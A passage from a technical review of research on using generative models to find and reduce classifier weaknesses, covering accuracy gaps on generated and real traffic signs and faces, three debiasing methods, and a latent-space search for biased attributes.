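| Faces | other eight | not named | 1.06 to 3.62 | 71.60 to 73.20 | 74.26 to 75.66 |

Paul and Burlina report the gaps and the lowest bins, and the highest bin is the sum of the two. For signs, the gap drops sharply after the third factor, from 13.47 points to 1.34. Paul and Burlina studied C_1 and C_7 further but left out C_5 because it seemed to change much the same things as C_7. For faces, the drop comes after the second factor and is less sharp, from 7.20 points to 3.62.

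The study doesn't state the overall accuracy on generated images, but the table puts bounds on it. Each factor's bins together contain the same images, so the overall accuracy must lie between the accuracies of the lowest and highest bins for every factor. That leaves a range of 82.12% to 82.76% for signs and 73.20% to 74.26% for faces.

If accuracy rose in a straight line from 65.80% to 88.73% across the bins of C_1, it would average 77.3%. The actual average is about five points higher, so accuracy must be near the top of this range in most bins and fall steeply in a few. The same is true of C_7 and C_5. For the two leading face factors, the midpoints between the lowest and highest accuracy are 74.2% and 73.7%, close to the overall average, which is consistent with a steady decline.

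### How large a gap chance produces

Even if a factor had no effect, accuracy would vary across ten bins by chance, and the gap compares the two most extreme. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) find that the difference between the best and worst group exaggerates the true differences, as do the other common summaries of unequal performance they examine. They show that, on average, the observed variance between groups exceeds the true variance by the mean sampling variance of the group accuracies. In their example with census income data, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

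Paul and Burlina give no margins of error, but the size of the problem follows from their design. At an accuracy of 82.4%, the standard error for one bin of 10,112 signs is

√(0.824 × 0.176 / 10,112) ≈ 0.0038, or 0.38 points.

The highest of ten independent normal values exceeds the lowest by 3.08 standard errors on average. Chance alone should therefore produce a gap of about 1.2 points on average, and a gap above 1.7 points in one case out of twenty. The seven smaller sign factors have gaps between 0.71 and 1.34 points, with a mean of 1.01. These gaps are indistinguishable from noise, so the order of these seven factors in the ranking is meaningless. The three large gaps are far too large to attribute to chance.

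The seven factors could still be harmful, since a real effect of half a point would be too small to distinguish from this noise. More images would help, and a generator can easily produce them. With ten times as many, the average chance gap would shrink to about 0.4 points.

For faces, by contrast, most of the minor factors do affect accuracy on generated images. A generated test set ten times the size of the real one has about 39,201 faces per bin, which gives a standard error of 0.22 points. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 0.7 points, and a gap above 1.0 only one time in twenty. All ten face factors have gaps above 1.0, although the smallest, at 1.06, is borderline. The third, fourth and fifth largest gaps, at 3.62, 3.59 and 3.38 points, are too close to rank.

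### The same classifiers on real photographs

To find out whether the discovered factors matter outside the generator, Paul and Burlina measured a corresponding property of real images for each factor they had named. For sign size, they used the area of the box annotators had drawn around the sign, scaled to between 0 and 1. For lighting, they converted each image to CIELAB, a colour space with a separate lightness channel, L, and averaged L over all pixels. They then sorted the real test images into ten bins by each measure.

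For skin colour they used the individual typology angle (ITA), which correlates with the skin types that dermatologists use:

ITA = (180/π) arctan((L − 50)/b),

where b runs from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. They formed only two groups, split at 17 degrees.

| Real factor | Gap on real images | Lowest real group | Gap on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign area | 3.33 | 96.24 | 22.93 |
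| Sign brightness | 2.10 | 97.37 | 18.46 |
| Face brightness | 6.07 | 78.20 | 8.77 |
| Skin colour | 5.27 | 76.83 | 7.20 |

The gaps on generated images are seven to nine times as large as on photographs for signs, but only about 1.4 times as large for faces. For both classifiers, the test on generated images ranked the two named factors in the same order as the test on photographs, but it greatly overestimated their effect for signs.

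The real gaps also have margins of error. If each bin holds a tenth of the test signs, about 1,011, the average gap expected by chance is again about 1.2 points, because the smaller number of images offsets the higher accuracy. Both sign gaps are larger than that, but the calculation treats every image as independent, and errors on GTSRB cluster in frames of the same sign. In Stallkamp and colleagues' comparison, the best network misclassified an over-exposed right-of-way sign in half its frames, presumably about 15. Fifteen errors in one brightness bin would lower its accuracy by 1.5 points, so one or two difficult signs could account for most of the 2.10-point gap.

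Differences in the mix of classes can also create an accuracy gap between bins. The bins of generated signs all have nearly the same mix, but nothing ensures this for photographs. One network in the same comparison, a multi-scale CNN, scored 99.87% on one group of prohibitory signs and 94.44% on the signs that end a restriction. A bin with many of the harder signs would score lower even if lighting had no effect. Mean brightness also depends on the sign's own colours, so a mostly white speed limit sign has a higher mean than a dark blue sign in the same light.

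The real gap for size may instead be too small. The 2021 version by Paul and Burlina describes the range of each real factor as "equally partitioned", which could mean ten equal ranges or ten equal numbers of images. If it means equal ranges of pixel area, the first bin would include signs up to about 65 × 65 pixels, because the largest sign in GTSRB measures 222 × 193. That bin would mix the tiny signs with many easier ones. The lowest size bin scored 96.24%, whereas the ResNet50 in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* scored only 87.68% on crops below 30 × 30 pixels. The two networks were trained differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

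It is also unclear whether box area and C_1 measure the same thing. GTSRB images vary in size, so Paul and Burlina must have resized them to 64 × 64 pixels. According to the dataset page of the Institut für Neuroinformatik, every image has a border of 10% around the sign, or at least 5 pixels. A sign 15 pixels wide with 5 pixels on each side fills 60% of the width, while one 200 pixels wide with 20 on each side fills 83%. After resizing, the signs are about 38 and 53 pixels wide, and the first is much blurrier. "Normalized" area could mean a pixel count before resizing, which would mainly track sharpness, or a share of the image, which would track how large the sign appears in the frame, as C_1 seems to.

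The angle used to measure skin colour depends on the lighting as well as the skin. Skin with L = 54 and b = 15 has an angle of 15 degrees, which puts the person in the darker group. A stronger lamp that raises L to 60 and leaves b unchanged gives an angle of 34 degrees, which puts the same person in the lighter group. In *TARA*, Paul and colleagues suspect that bright lights shining on celebrities distort the measure in this way. They split CelebA at 28 degrees, whereas the later study uses 17 but cites *TARA* for its cut-off. The stronger lamp moves the person across either cut-off. Part of the gap for skin colour could therefore be due to lighting.

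*TARA* does report margins of error, which show how uncertain a gap can be. On 2,400 retinal photographs, its unmodified classifier had a gap of 3.5 points between light and dark eyes, with a margin of error of 3.7 points.

### Errors that come from the generator

The sign classifier scores 98.49% on photographs and about 82.4% on generated signs. Even in the best bin of the most influential factor, it reaches only 88.73%, so the generated images are harder for reasons unrelated to any single C_i.

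*How good is my GAN?* (2018) uses this comparison to test the generator. It calls the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones "GAN-test", and argues that it should ideally be close to the accuracy on real validation images. The gap is 16 points for the sign generator and about 8 for the face generator. Some generated signs may show the wrong class or no recognisable class, and the program counts any classifier answer that differs from the requested label as an error.

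If such failures were equally common at every sign size, they would lower accuracy in every bin and slightly shrink the gap, but if they are more common at some sizes, they create a gap by themselves. For example, a classifier might read 98.5% of correctly drawn signs at every size, while the generator draws the requested sign correctly 90% of the time in its best size bin and 67% in its worst. If every badly drawn sign counts as an error, accuracy would be 88.7% in the best bin and 66.0% in the worst. These figures nearly match those reported for C_1, even though the classifier in this example doesn't depend on size.

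The real gap of 3.33 suggests that size has some effect, so this extreme case probably isn't the full explanation. Retraining on generated signs also raised accuracy considerably in the worst size bin, so many of those images must contain usable information about the class. But the published figures don't show how much of the 22.93 points is due to the classifier and how much to the generator.

The way the test draws its factors probably makes the problem worse. Under the normal distribution used in training, 3.2% of draws fall between 1.6 and 2, compared with 15.5% between 0 and 0.4. The generator received far less training at the ends of the range, so its images may be worse there. In the test, each of these bins holds 10% of the images. A typical test image also has five of its ten factors beyond ±1, compared with about three in training. A few bad bins at the ends would produce the uneven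 decline described above, though the study doesn't report which bins scored lowest.

Accuracy on generated images can be much closer to real accuracy than it was for the signs. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained one GAN on CIFAR-10 and another on Tiny ImageNet, two datasets of small everyday photographs, and used each to predict the real test accuracy of many different networks. Predicting that real accuracy equals accuracy on the generated images gave an R² of 0.804 on CIFAR-10 and 0.918 on Tiny ImageNet. The 16-point difference for signs is therefore a fault of this generator or of the way the test sampled from it. However, a generator can predict overall accuracy well and still produce poor images of one kind, so the result doesn't validate gaps between bins.

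One could check this directly by showing people generated signs from each bin, without the requested label, and asking them to name the class. If people recognize the requested sign but the classifier doesn't, the error comes from the classifier, whereas it comes from the generator if people see a different sign or a smudge.

### Naming a factor by eye

The names in the ranking come from looking at traversals. Inspecting them can show that size is the most visible change when C_1 varies in those examples, and can reveal an obvious mixture of two properties.

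Looking at a handful of examples can't establish that only the size of the signs changes. If the signs also lose contrast as they shrink, a viewer will notice the shrinking, but the lost contrast may cause the errors. A handful of examples also provides little evidence about the remaining classes, or about how well the range from −2 to 2 matches the sizes a camera would record. Paul and Burlina warn against declaring a classifier fair from the generated test alone, without either examining the factor closely or testing on real data. They also say it is unknown what determines which factors the model can control.

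The names of the two lighting factors for signs, C_7 and C_5, don't show whether they are different properties, such as overall brightness and contrast, or one property that the generator split in two. If they are one property, neither gap measures the full dependence on lighting. C_5 still varies at random within every bin of C_7, so even the darkest bin contains signs that C_5 has brightened. Leaving C_5 out of the later experiments is reasonable if it duplicates C_7, but not if it is a separate weakness.

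Measurement could replace part of this judgement. Mean luminance is as easy to compute on a generated image as on a photograph. If it rises steadily with C_7 and hardly changes with the other factors, "brightness" is an accurate name for C_7. The same data would show what C_5 does, and could be used to compare real and generated signs at equal luminance. Paul and Burlina don't report such a check. They measured luminance only on the real images, which gives the size of the real gap but doesn't confirm that C_7 is the same factor.

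### Global and local factors

All these factors affect the whole image. Paul and Burlina call them global, as opposed to local factors, which affect a single object in a scene, such as one vehicle in a street or one person in a crowd. They say that finding only global factors is a limitation of their generator and of most other discovery methods. To their knowledge, researchers had done little work on local factors.

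Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, had already examined the individual style values that control each layer of StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. They found many that each change one attribute in a small part of the image and leave the rest largely unchanged, which makes local changes possible without retraining the generator. This isn't enough for street scenes, where a method would have to find a property of one car among several and follow that car as it moves around the frame.

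The limitation matters less for GTSRB than for street scenes, since each image is a crop around a single sign. But some errors still have local causes. Stallkamp and colleagues found that reflections and graffiti covering part of a sign caused several of the best network's mistakes. If none of the ten factors adds graffiti to a sign, the ranking can't show how much graffiti harms the classifier's performance.

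## Three interventions on the same classifiers

Paul and Burlina tried three methods of making the sign and face classifiers less dependent on a discovered factor. Semantic augmentation adds generated images to the training data, adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second network, and coherence regularisation penalises outputs that change with the factor. They applied each method to each of the ten factors separately, producing 30 retrained classifiers for signs and 30 for faces. They left combinations of the methods to future work.

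### Semantic augmentation

Paul and Burlina (2021), in *Generalizing Fairness*, an earlier version of the study, describe the procedures in the most detail. To make the sign classifier less dependent on size, they draw C_1 uniformly from −2 to 2 and the generator's other inputs from their usual distributions. Each image's label is the class that the program requested from the generator. They add a fixed number of these images to the real training set and train as usual. With n real and m generated images, the loss is

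L = (1/(n + m)) × [Σ over real images of −ln F_y(x) + Σ over generated images of −ln F_y(x̂)],

where F_y(x) is the probability that the classifier F gives to the label y. They don't state m.

As in the generated test set, the even spread includes more very small and very large signs than an ordinary sample from the generator would.

The method assumes that each generated image shows the requested class. If a request for a 30 km/h sign produces something closer to an 80, the classifier learns to label it as a 30. This can lower accuracy on photographs while raising it on generated test images, which probably contain the same mistake.

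### Adversarial debiasing

Here a second network, the adversary A, receives the classifier's features R and the correct label Y, and predicts the value S of the factor. The features come from the layer just before the final one. Paul and colleagues used the same objective in *TARA*:

min over F, max over A: H(Y; F(X)) − β H(S; A(R, Y)).

H is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a network gives to the correct value, and β is a weight. Training alternates between a step that improves A's predictions of the factor and a step that changes F so that it classifies well while its features make A's predictions worse.

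A receives the label because the factor may be correlated with the class. If most small signs are speed limits, an adversary without the label could predict size from any feature that identifies speed limits, and training would penalise F for having that feature. With the label, the objective requires independence only within each class, which is the condition Veitch and colleagues derive for cases where the label causes the image.

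The adversary can still destroy features that the task needs. Sharp edges inside a sign help to identify the number, but they also reveal that the sign is large. The objective can even temporarily reward F for reducing classification to guessing. Suppose the factor has two equally common values. An adversary that has learned nothing gives each a probability of 0.5, so its cross-entropy is 0.69 nats. If an update to F makes A assign only 0.01 to the correct value, the cross-entropy rises to 4.61. With β = 1, this lowers F's loss by 3.91 nats, while going from perfect classification to uniform guessing among 43 classes adds ln 43, or 3.76. A will soon adapt and remove the gain, but by then F may have lost its useful features. Paul and Burlina don't report their value of β.

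The objective had worked better when people chose the factor. In *TARA*, Paul and colleagues combined the objective with generated images of a group missing from the training data. For faces, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 73.7% and the accuracy gap fell from 21.7 to 11.8 points. For retinal photographs, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 78.8% and the gap fell from 10.5 to 0.5 points. Paul and colleagues warned that generators such as InfoStyleGAN would be harder to use this way, because a factor the generator discovers must match the factor of interest and remains partly entangled with others.

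### Coherence regularisation

For coherence regularisation, the program generates an image X̂, then generates it again with only C_i changed, giving X̂′. The loss in *Generalizing Fairness* is

L(F) = E[−ln F_Y(X)] + E[KL(F(X̂) ‖ F(X̂′))],

where X is a photograph with label Y. The program makes new pairs at every training step instead of using a fixed set. Since the penalty doesn't use the label of the generated image, a badly drawn sign does no harm as long as both versions show the same thing. But if the number on a sign changes along with its size, the penalty punishes the classifier for reading both versions correctly.

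The KL penalty is also zero when F's output is constant but wrong, for example if F calls every generated image a 30 km/h sign with probability 1. The classification term prevents this on photographs, but not on generated images if F can tell the two apart. Paul and Burlina give only the KL term as the loss in the 2022 version, which would allow a constant output everywhere. The retrained sign classifiers still got about 96% to 98% of photographs right, so training presumably kept the classification term.

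Even without this shortcut, the penalty may pull the outputs in the wrong direction. If the first class is correct and F outputs (0.9, 0.1) for a large sign and (0.6, 0.4) for its small version, the penalty disappears when both outputs become (0.9, 0.1). It also disappears when both become (0.6, 0.4), which makes F less confident in the correct class for the large sign and no more confident for the small one.

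The idea comes from consistency training, which uses unlabelled images. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the classifier predicts different classes for an unlabelled image and an altered copy of it. The paper explains why this works by linking any two images that an alteration can turn into each other. Consistency passes a label from one image to every image connected with it, so each connected group needs at least one labelled image. If a group contains 1% of all images and the developer labels 100 at random, the chance that the group has no label is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The classifier may then give the whole group the same wrong answer. In coherence regularisation, changes in C_i link generated signs only to other generated signs, so these links can't pass on labels from photographs.

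Xie and colleagues also assume that an alteration keeps the correct label, produces an image that could occur in the data, and can be undone. They hold the prediction on the original image fixed, so training adjusts only the prediction on the altered copy. On CIFAR-10 they apply the penalty only when the classifier gives some class a probability above 0.8. Paul and Burlina describe neither safeguard, so training could move confident predictions towards uncertain ones.

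An earlier method, described by Coors, Condurache and colleagues in *Learning Transformation Invariant Representations with Weak Supervision*, had worked on GTSRB. It distorted each sign twice, as if seen from different angles and distances, and penalised differences between the two predictions. With 50 labelled images per class (2,150 in total), the test error, averaged over five runs, fell from 14.8% with augmentation alone to 9.6%. Part of this gain may come from the unlabelled signs, which augmentation alone couldn't use. For labelled images, the classification loss also applied to both distorted copies, so a constant wrong answer would have increased that loss on the same images that the penalty used.

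Such penalties help less when labels are plentiful. On rotated handwritten digits, Coors and colleagues reduced the error from 14.8% to 13.4% with 100 labelled images, but only from 3.7% to 3.6% with 12,000. On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues raised accuracy from 58.84% to 68.78% with a tenth of the labels, and from 78.43% to 79.05% with all the labels plus 1.3 million extra unlabelled images. Paul and Burlina had class labels for all their training images, so even a well-tuned penalty might not have raised overall accuracy much.

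The other predecessor uses counterfactual images of real people. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, trained an encoder and a generator on faces with labelled attributes. They also specified a causal graph, which states which attributes affect which others. To change someone's hair colour, the encoder converts the photograph into a latent vector, and the generator produces one image with the original attributes, x_r, and one with the new attributes, x_c. The classifier's loss is

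BCE(y, F(x)) + λ MSE(logits(x_r), logits(x_c)),

where BCE is the cross-entropy for two classes, MSE is the mean squared difference, and the logits are the classifier's scores before conversion to probabilities. They compare x_c with x_r, not with the photograph x, because the generator doesn't reproduce photographs exactly.

Their classifier predicted whether people had called a celebrity attractive. Its bias for a given change to the images was the share of answers that switched from "not attractive" to "attractive" minus the share that switched the other way. For a change to black hair and pale skin, the penalty reduced the bias from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.3%. Zero bias by this measure doesn't mean the output is invariant. Brightening the images changed 19.2% of the answers, but the bias was only −0.001 because the changes in the two directions nearly cancelled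 out.

Dash and colleagues know in advance which attributes to change. Coherence regularisation uses C_i in place of those attributes, so it needs no labels or causal graph, but it is less certain what the two images have in common.

### Settings and scores

Paul and Burlina evaluate the retrained classifiers in three settings. In the unsupervised setting, nobody has labels for any factor, so they repeat the test on generated images. In the generalisation setting, they measure the same classifiers' gap on photographs, using the real factor that C_i resembles, such as sign area for C_1. In the semi-supervised setting, some photographs have labels for the real factor, and they use these labels to choose among the 30 retrained classifiers.

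To combine accuracy and the accuracy gap in one number, they use the compound accuracy improvement (CAI), which they take from *TARA*:

CAI_λ = λ × (gap before − gap after) + (1 − λ) × (accuracy after − accuracy before).

For semantic augmentation on sign size with λ = 0.5, this gives

0.5 × (22.93 − 4.12) + 0.5 × (98.66 − 98.49) = 9.49.

The accuracies always come from photographs, but in the unsupervised setting the gaps come from generated images. Here the gap contributes 9.405 points to the score and the accuracy only 0.085, so the score almost entirely reflects the test on generated images.

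CAI can be positive even when accuracy falls sharply. A classifier with 80% accuracy at every sign size would have a gap of zero and a CAI of 0.5 × 22.93 + 0.5 × (80 − 98.49) = 2.22. This counts as an improvement, although the classifier would get 20% of photographs wrong, up from 1.5%.

### Results on generated images

Semantic augmentation reduced the gap most for each of the influential factors:

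| Discovered factor | Gap before | Augmentation | Adversarial | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, C_1 (size) | 22.93 | 4.12 | 10.84 | 34.85 |
| Signs, C_7 (lighting) | 18.46 | 2.81 | 4.45 | 15.65 |
| Signs, C_5 (lighting) | 13.47 | 2.89 | 5.87 | 10.86 |
| Faces, C_5 (lighting) | 8.77 | 1.02 | 1.36 | 7.86 |
| Faces, C_4 (skin colour) | 7.20 | 1.05 | 3.99 | 2.12 |

Coherence regularisation made the dependence on sign size worse. Accuracy fell from 65.80% to 48.50% in the worst size bin and from 88.73% to 83.35% in the best, so the gap between them grew from 22.93 to 34.85 points. A constant output would have made accuracy equal in all bins, so it can't explain this result. A gap of 34.85 points means that at least about 35% of the classifier's answers must change when otherwise identical signs move from the best size bin to the worst. The training therefore failed to achieve the consistency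 that the penalty was meant to enforce.

The penalty may have been too weak, since its weight in the formula is 1, whereas Coors and colleagues used 10 on GTSRB. Paul and Burlina instead suspect the generator, because changing a sign factor sometimes also changed the sign's rotation or blurriness. They suggest that coherence regularisation and adversarial debiasing may not be able to handle such side effects.

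Adversarial debiasing lowered accuracy on photographs for all ten sign factors and all ten face factors. The worst case was sign factor C_2, where accuracy fell from 98.49% to 21.43%. Before retraining, the accuracy gap for C_2 was only 0.71 points, the smallest of all and no larger than chance would produce, so there was nothing to repair. The method can do damage even when a factor is harmless, because the adversary's loss depends on whether the features reveal the factor, not on whether accuracy varies with it. After retraining, the gap was only 1.05 points because the classifier was about equally inaccurate at every value of C_2. This was a single run, and Paul and Burlina don't explain the collapse in accuracy.

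The method was also unreliable for faces. Accuracy on photographs fell to 50.03% for C_7, and the gap on generated faces grew for five of the ten factors. For C_3, it rose from 1.06 to 5.92 points.

Semantic augmentation avoided such collapses, but the same generator made its training and test images. A classifier can therefore improve on this test by learning the generator's peculiarities, including its mistakes. This seems to have happened with faces. After augmentation on C_5, accuracy on generated faces rose from 73–74% to at least 86.34% in every bin, while accuracy on photographs fell from 81.34% to 79.45%. The test by Dash and colleagues has the same weakness, since they measured the reduction in bias on counterfactuals from the model that had supplied the training pairs.

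### Results on photographs

Each cell below gives the accuracy gap for the real factor, with overall accuracy on photographs in brackets. The retrained classifiers are those for the look-alike factors: C_1 and C_7 for signs, and C_5 and C_4 for faces.

| Real factor | Before | Augmentation | Adversarial | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign area | 3.33 (98.49) | 2.83 (98.66) | 2.83 (97.99) | 5.56 (96.31) |
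| Sign brightness | 2.10 (98.49) | 3.32 (99.06) | 3.13 (98.01) | 3.81 (95.96) |
| Face brightness | 6.07 (81.34) | 6.86 (79.45) | 10.41 (74.11) | 4.64 (80.38) |
| Skin colour | 5.27 (81.34) | 5.32 (82.53) | 2.86 (80.12) | 3.96 (81.48) |

Semantic augmentation reduced the sign-size gap by 18.81 points on generated images but by only 0.50 points on photographs, or about five signs if each bin holds about 1,011 photographs. Adversarial debiasing reduced the gap on photographs by the same amount but lowered overall accuracy. Coherence regularisation widened the gap and increased the number of misread signs from about 153 to 373 out of 10,112.

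All three methods widened the accuracy gap for real lighting. After augmentation on C_7, accuracy rose from 99.47% to 99.82% in the best brightness bin but fell from 97.37% to 96.50% in the worst. The classifier became more accurate overall but less even across brightness bins. This may be because C_7 and average brightness are different properties, or it may be due to chance. All three comparisons use the same original classifier, so if its gap of 2.10 points was low by chance, all three methods would appear to widen the gap. The three increases are therefore weaker evidence than increases in three separate experiments would be.

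Coherence regularisation did best on real face factors, with a CAI at λ = 0.5 of 0.23 for brightness and 0.72 for skin colour. Semantic augmentation scored −1.34 and 0.57, and adversarial debiasing −5.78 and 0.59. For brightness, however, the accuracy gap shrank only because the best bin fell from 84.27% to 82.72%, while the worst bin barely changed, from 78.20% to 78.08%. The skin colour result is more useful because accuracy in the worse-off group rose from 76.83% to 78.09%, and the other group lost only 0.05 points.

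Adversarial debiasing left the smallest accuracy gap for skin colour, but about two thirds of the reduction came from lower accuracy in the group that started with the higher accuracy. It still has the highest CAI for skin colour at λ = 0.75, which gives the gap three times the weight of accuracy. Which method ranks first therefore depends on λ.

It isn't clear why coherence regularisation worked better on faces than on signs. The method doesn't use the labels of generated images, which may have helped with faces because the age of a generated face is harder to control than the type of a generated sign. The generated faces may also resemble photographs more closely for this purpose than the generated signs do, since the original gaps on generated and real faces were similar.

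### Differences between the versions

Paul and Burlina report one result for each combination of method and factor, again without error bars. Some figures also differ between versions of the study. Most of the differences are small, such as the original face classifier's accuracy, which is 81.24% in *Generalizing Fairness* and 81.34% in the 2022 version. But the accuracy after augmentation on face factor C_4 is 78.79% in 2021 and 82.53% in 2022, so augmentation made the classifier worse on photographs according to the first figure and better according to the second. This difference of 3.74 points is larger than most of the effects the study reports.

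They also swapped the names of the two face factors, calling C_5 skin colour and C_4 lighting in 2021 and the reverse in 2022. The generalisation results depend on these names because the names determine which real factor each retrained classifier should be tested on. If the earlier names were right, the rows for face brightness and skin colour test the wrong classifiers.

Two other figures in the 2022 version are doubtful. After augmentation on C_5, the reported lowest accuracy in any brightness bin of real faces (79.93%) is higher than the reported overall accuracy (79.45%), which is impossible. For augmentation on sign size, the published paper gives 79.31% as the lowest accuracy in any bin of generated signs, but an appendix to another 2022 copy gives 94.29%, as does the 2021 version. The higher figure is more plausible because the corresponding figures for the other nine factors are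 all above 95%.

### Choosing with labels for the real factor

ACAI is Paul and Burlina's name for the selection procedure in the semi-supervised setting. For sign area, it selected semantic augmentation on C_4, which reduced the gap from 3.33 to 1.42 points and raised accuracy to 99.12%. For sign brightness, it selected augmentation on C_9, which gave a gap of 1.67 points and an accuracy of 98.93%.

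The factor that looks like sign area is C_1, which visibly changes sign size. Augmentation on C_1 left a gap of 2.83 points for sign area, twice the gap left by augmentation on C_4. C_4 and C_9 had little influence in the original test, with gaps of 0.87 and 1.34 points on generated signs, so a developer without labels for the real factors would have had no reason to choose either.

The same happened with faces. Selection using the labels led to augmentation on C_2 for brightness, which reduced the gap from 6.07 to 5.41 points, and coherence regularisation on C_1 for skin colour, which reduced the gap from 5.27 to 3.07. In the original test on generated faces, C_2 had the sixth-largest gap and C_1 the ninth-largest.

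C_4 might affect the classifier's handling of small signs in a way the traversals don't show. But choosing the best of 30 classifiers also favours those that scored well by chance. If all 30 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. Testing the chosen classifier on separate photographs would remove this advantage. Paul and Burlina describe the labelled photographs as a validation set, but they also say that the method scores highest because it can use any factor and any intervention. Having more options guarantees the highest score only if they chose and tested the classifiers on the same photographs.

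### Targeting a factor or adding data

Semantic augmentation gives the classifier more labelled images and also spreads one factor evenly across them. Training a classifier on the same number of generated images, with every factor drawn from its usual distribution, would help separate the effects of these two changes, but Paul and Burlina report no such control.

Their results for the less influential factors partly make up for this. Augmentation on C_2, which had almost no effect on the original classifier, raised the lowest accuracy in any bin of generated signs from 82.09% to 97.67%. It also raised accuracy on photographs to 99.11%, higher than after augmentation on size or lighting. In the 2021 figures, accuracy on photographs after augmentation averages 98.84% both for the three influential sign factors and for the other seven. For faces, the lowest accuracy in any bin of generated images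 after augmentation is between 85.69% and 86.51%, whichever factor they chose.

Augmentation on C_2 must also have helped with small signs. Its worst bin had an accuracy of 97.67%, so the classifier got at most 2.33% of the whole generated test set wrong. Even if all these errors were in one size bin, accuracy there would be 76.7%, about 11 points higher than in the worst size bin before retraining. The improvement is probably larger, since the errors are unlikely to all be in one bin. Some improvement is to be expected because the images generated for C_2 also vary in size and lighting.

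Coherence regularisation uses generated images without their labels, while augmentation uses the labels too. For the seven less influential sign factors, the lowest accuracy in any bin was between 79.96% and 81.57% with coherence regularisation, close to the original 82%, and between 95.29% and 97.67% with augmentation. Much of augmentation's gain on generated signs therefore seems to come from training on labelled images from the same generator, regardless of the factor.

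Targeting may still add something. For C_1, augmentation left a gap of 4.12 points on generated signs, but Paul and Burlina don't report the gap for C_1 after augmentation on another factor. If that gap were also about 4 points, the search for influential factors would have contributed nothing to the repair, whereas a gap of 10 points would mean that targeting accounted for a substantial part of the improvement, at least on generated images. Paul and Burlina could have measured this gap without further training by testing the existing classifiers on all ten factors instead of only the one each was meant to correct.

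## Searching for the attribute that sways a classifier

Paul and Burlina fixed their ten factors before they tested either classifier, so they could have missed a weakness that none of the ten captured. Other researchers start from a trained classifier, search a generator's latent space for the direction that most changes the classifier's output, and only then examine what that direction changes in the image.

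Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, defined this search as a separate task. In their terms, the target attribute is the property the classifier predicts, and a biased attribute is any other property that changes the prediction when it alone changes. The classifier is therefore not invariant to a biased attribute in the equal-output sense.

### An attribute as a direction

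Work on image editing had found that a flat boundary in latent space can often separate two values of an attribute, such as wearing glasses and not wearing them. This boundary is a hyperplane, the set of latent vectors z for which w·z + o = 0. The normal vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and the number o sets the boundary's position. Image-editing methods learn w and o from labelled images. Li and Xu have no labels for the attribute they seek, so they start with a random hyperplane and adjust it to maximize the change in the classifier's output as z moves along the normal.

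At each step, the program draws a random z and moves it onto the hyperplane:

z₀ = z − ((w·z + o)/‖w‖²) w.

It then generates N images G(z₀ + α_i w/‖w‖), with the α_i evenly spaced, from −3 to 3 for faces. If w represents glasses, the images should run from a face without glasses to the same face with them. The classifier gives each image a probability p_i for the target attribute, and the program computes the mean absolute change between neighbouring images:

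TV = (|p_2 − p_1| + … + |p_N − p_(N−1)|)/(N − 1).

The total variation (TV) is the average absolute difference between consecutive outputs. For outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, it is (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25. The total variation loss is −ln TV, or about 1.39 here, so reducing the loss increases TV. The program adjusts w and o 1,000 times, while the generator and the classifier stay fixed.

The measure counts both increases and decreases in the output. Outputs of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.5, twice the previous value, although the first and last outputs are the same. The search can therefore find a factor that matters only in the middle of its range, but the measure also gives high scores to outputs that fluctuate for no visible reason.

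An obvious way to change the output of a gender classifier is to change the gender of the face. To prevent this, Li and Xu add an orthogonality penalty,

L_⊥ = w·w_t + Σ w·w_k,

where w_t is the normal for the target attribute and the w_k are the normals for attributes the user already knows about. Each product is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. The full loss is −ln TV + λL_⊥, with λ = 100 for faces. Taken literally, the formula would reward a w that points exactly away from w_t, which shows the target attribute in reverse. The near-zero similarities to the target on faces suggest that the program penalises the size of each product instead. The penalty also requires labels, because Li and Xu learn w_t and the w_k from labelled images. Only the attribute they are looking for is unlabelled.

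Even with the penalty, the search tends to find mixtures of attributes. Suppose that moving one unit along the direction for size changes the output by 0.03, moving one unit along the direction for brightness changes it by 0.04, and the effects add up. A one-unit move that combines these directions in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8 changes the output by 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.05. The direction of greatest change is therefore a mixture of the two, even if the latent space separates size and brightness perfectly. The penalty can remove brightness from the mixture only if someone has already listed it.

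### Tests with a known answer

Li and Xu first tested the method on classifiers they had deliberately biased. They used dSprites and SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys with four recorded attributes, including category and lighting. They made one attribute the target and skewed the training data so that 90% of the images with one value of the target had the same value of a second attribute. They then searched the ten-dimensional latent space of a VAE for the second attribute, with all remaining attributes listed as known.

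They report 480 settings, each a combination of target attribute, biased attribute and one of five kinds of VAE. Four attributes on SmallNORB and five on dSprites give only 160 such combinations, so the figure probably counts each combination once for each of the three methods they compared.

One of the two baselines uses the VAE's latent variables as candidate directions. The other is the Hessian Penalty, a disentanglement method that Peebles and colleagues published in 2020. It looks for directions whose effects on the image don't depend on each other, by penalising the second derivatives that measure how a move along one direction alters the effect of a move along another. It doesn't use the classifier to find these directions. For both baselines, Li and Xu discarded the candidate closest to the target attribute and chose the remaining one with the highest TV.

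They scored each result by the absolute cosine between its normal and the normal they learned from labels. A score of 1 means the two normals are parallel, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Their main measure is the similarity to the true biased attribute minus the similarity to the target.

| Dataset | Method | Similarity to biased attribute | Similarity to target | Difference | Share of settings with best difference |
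|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | VAE variables | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 17% |
| SmallNORB | Hessian Penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | −0.02 | 32% |
| SmallNORB | Li and Xu | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 52% |
| dSprites | VAE variables | 0.11 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 22% |
| dSprites | Hessian Penalty | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 41% |
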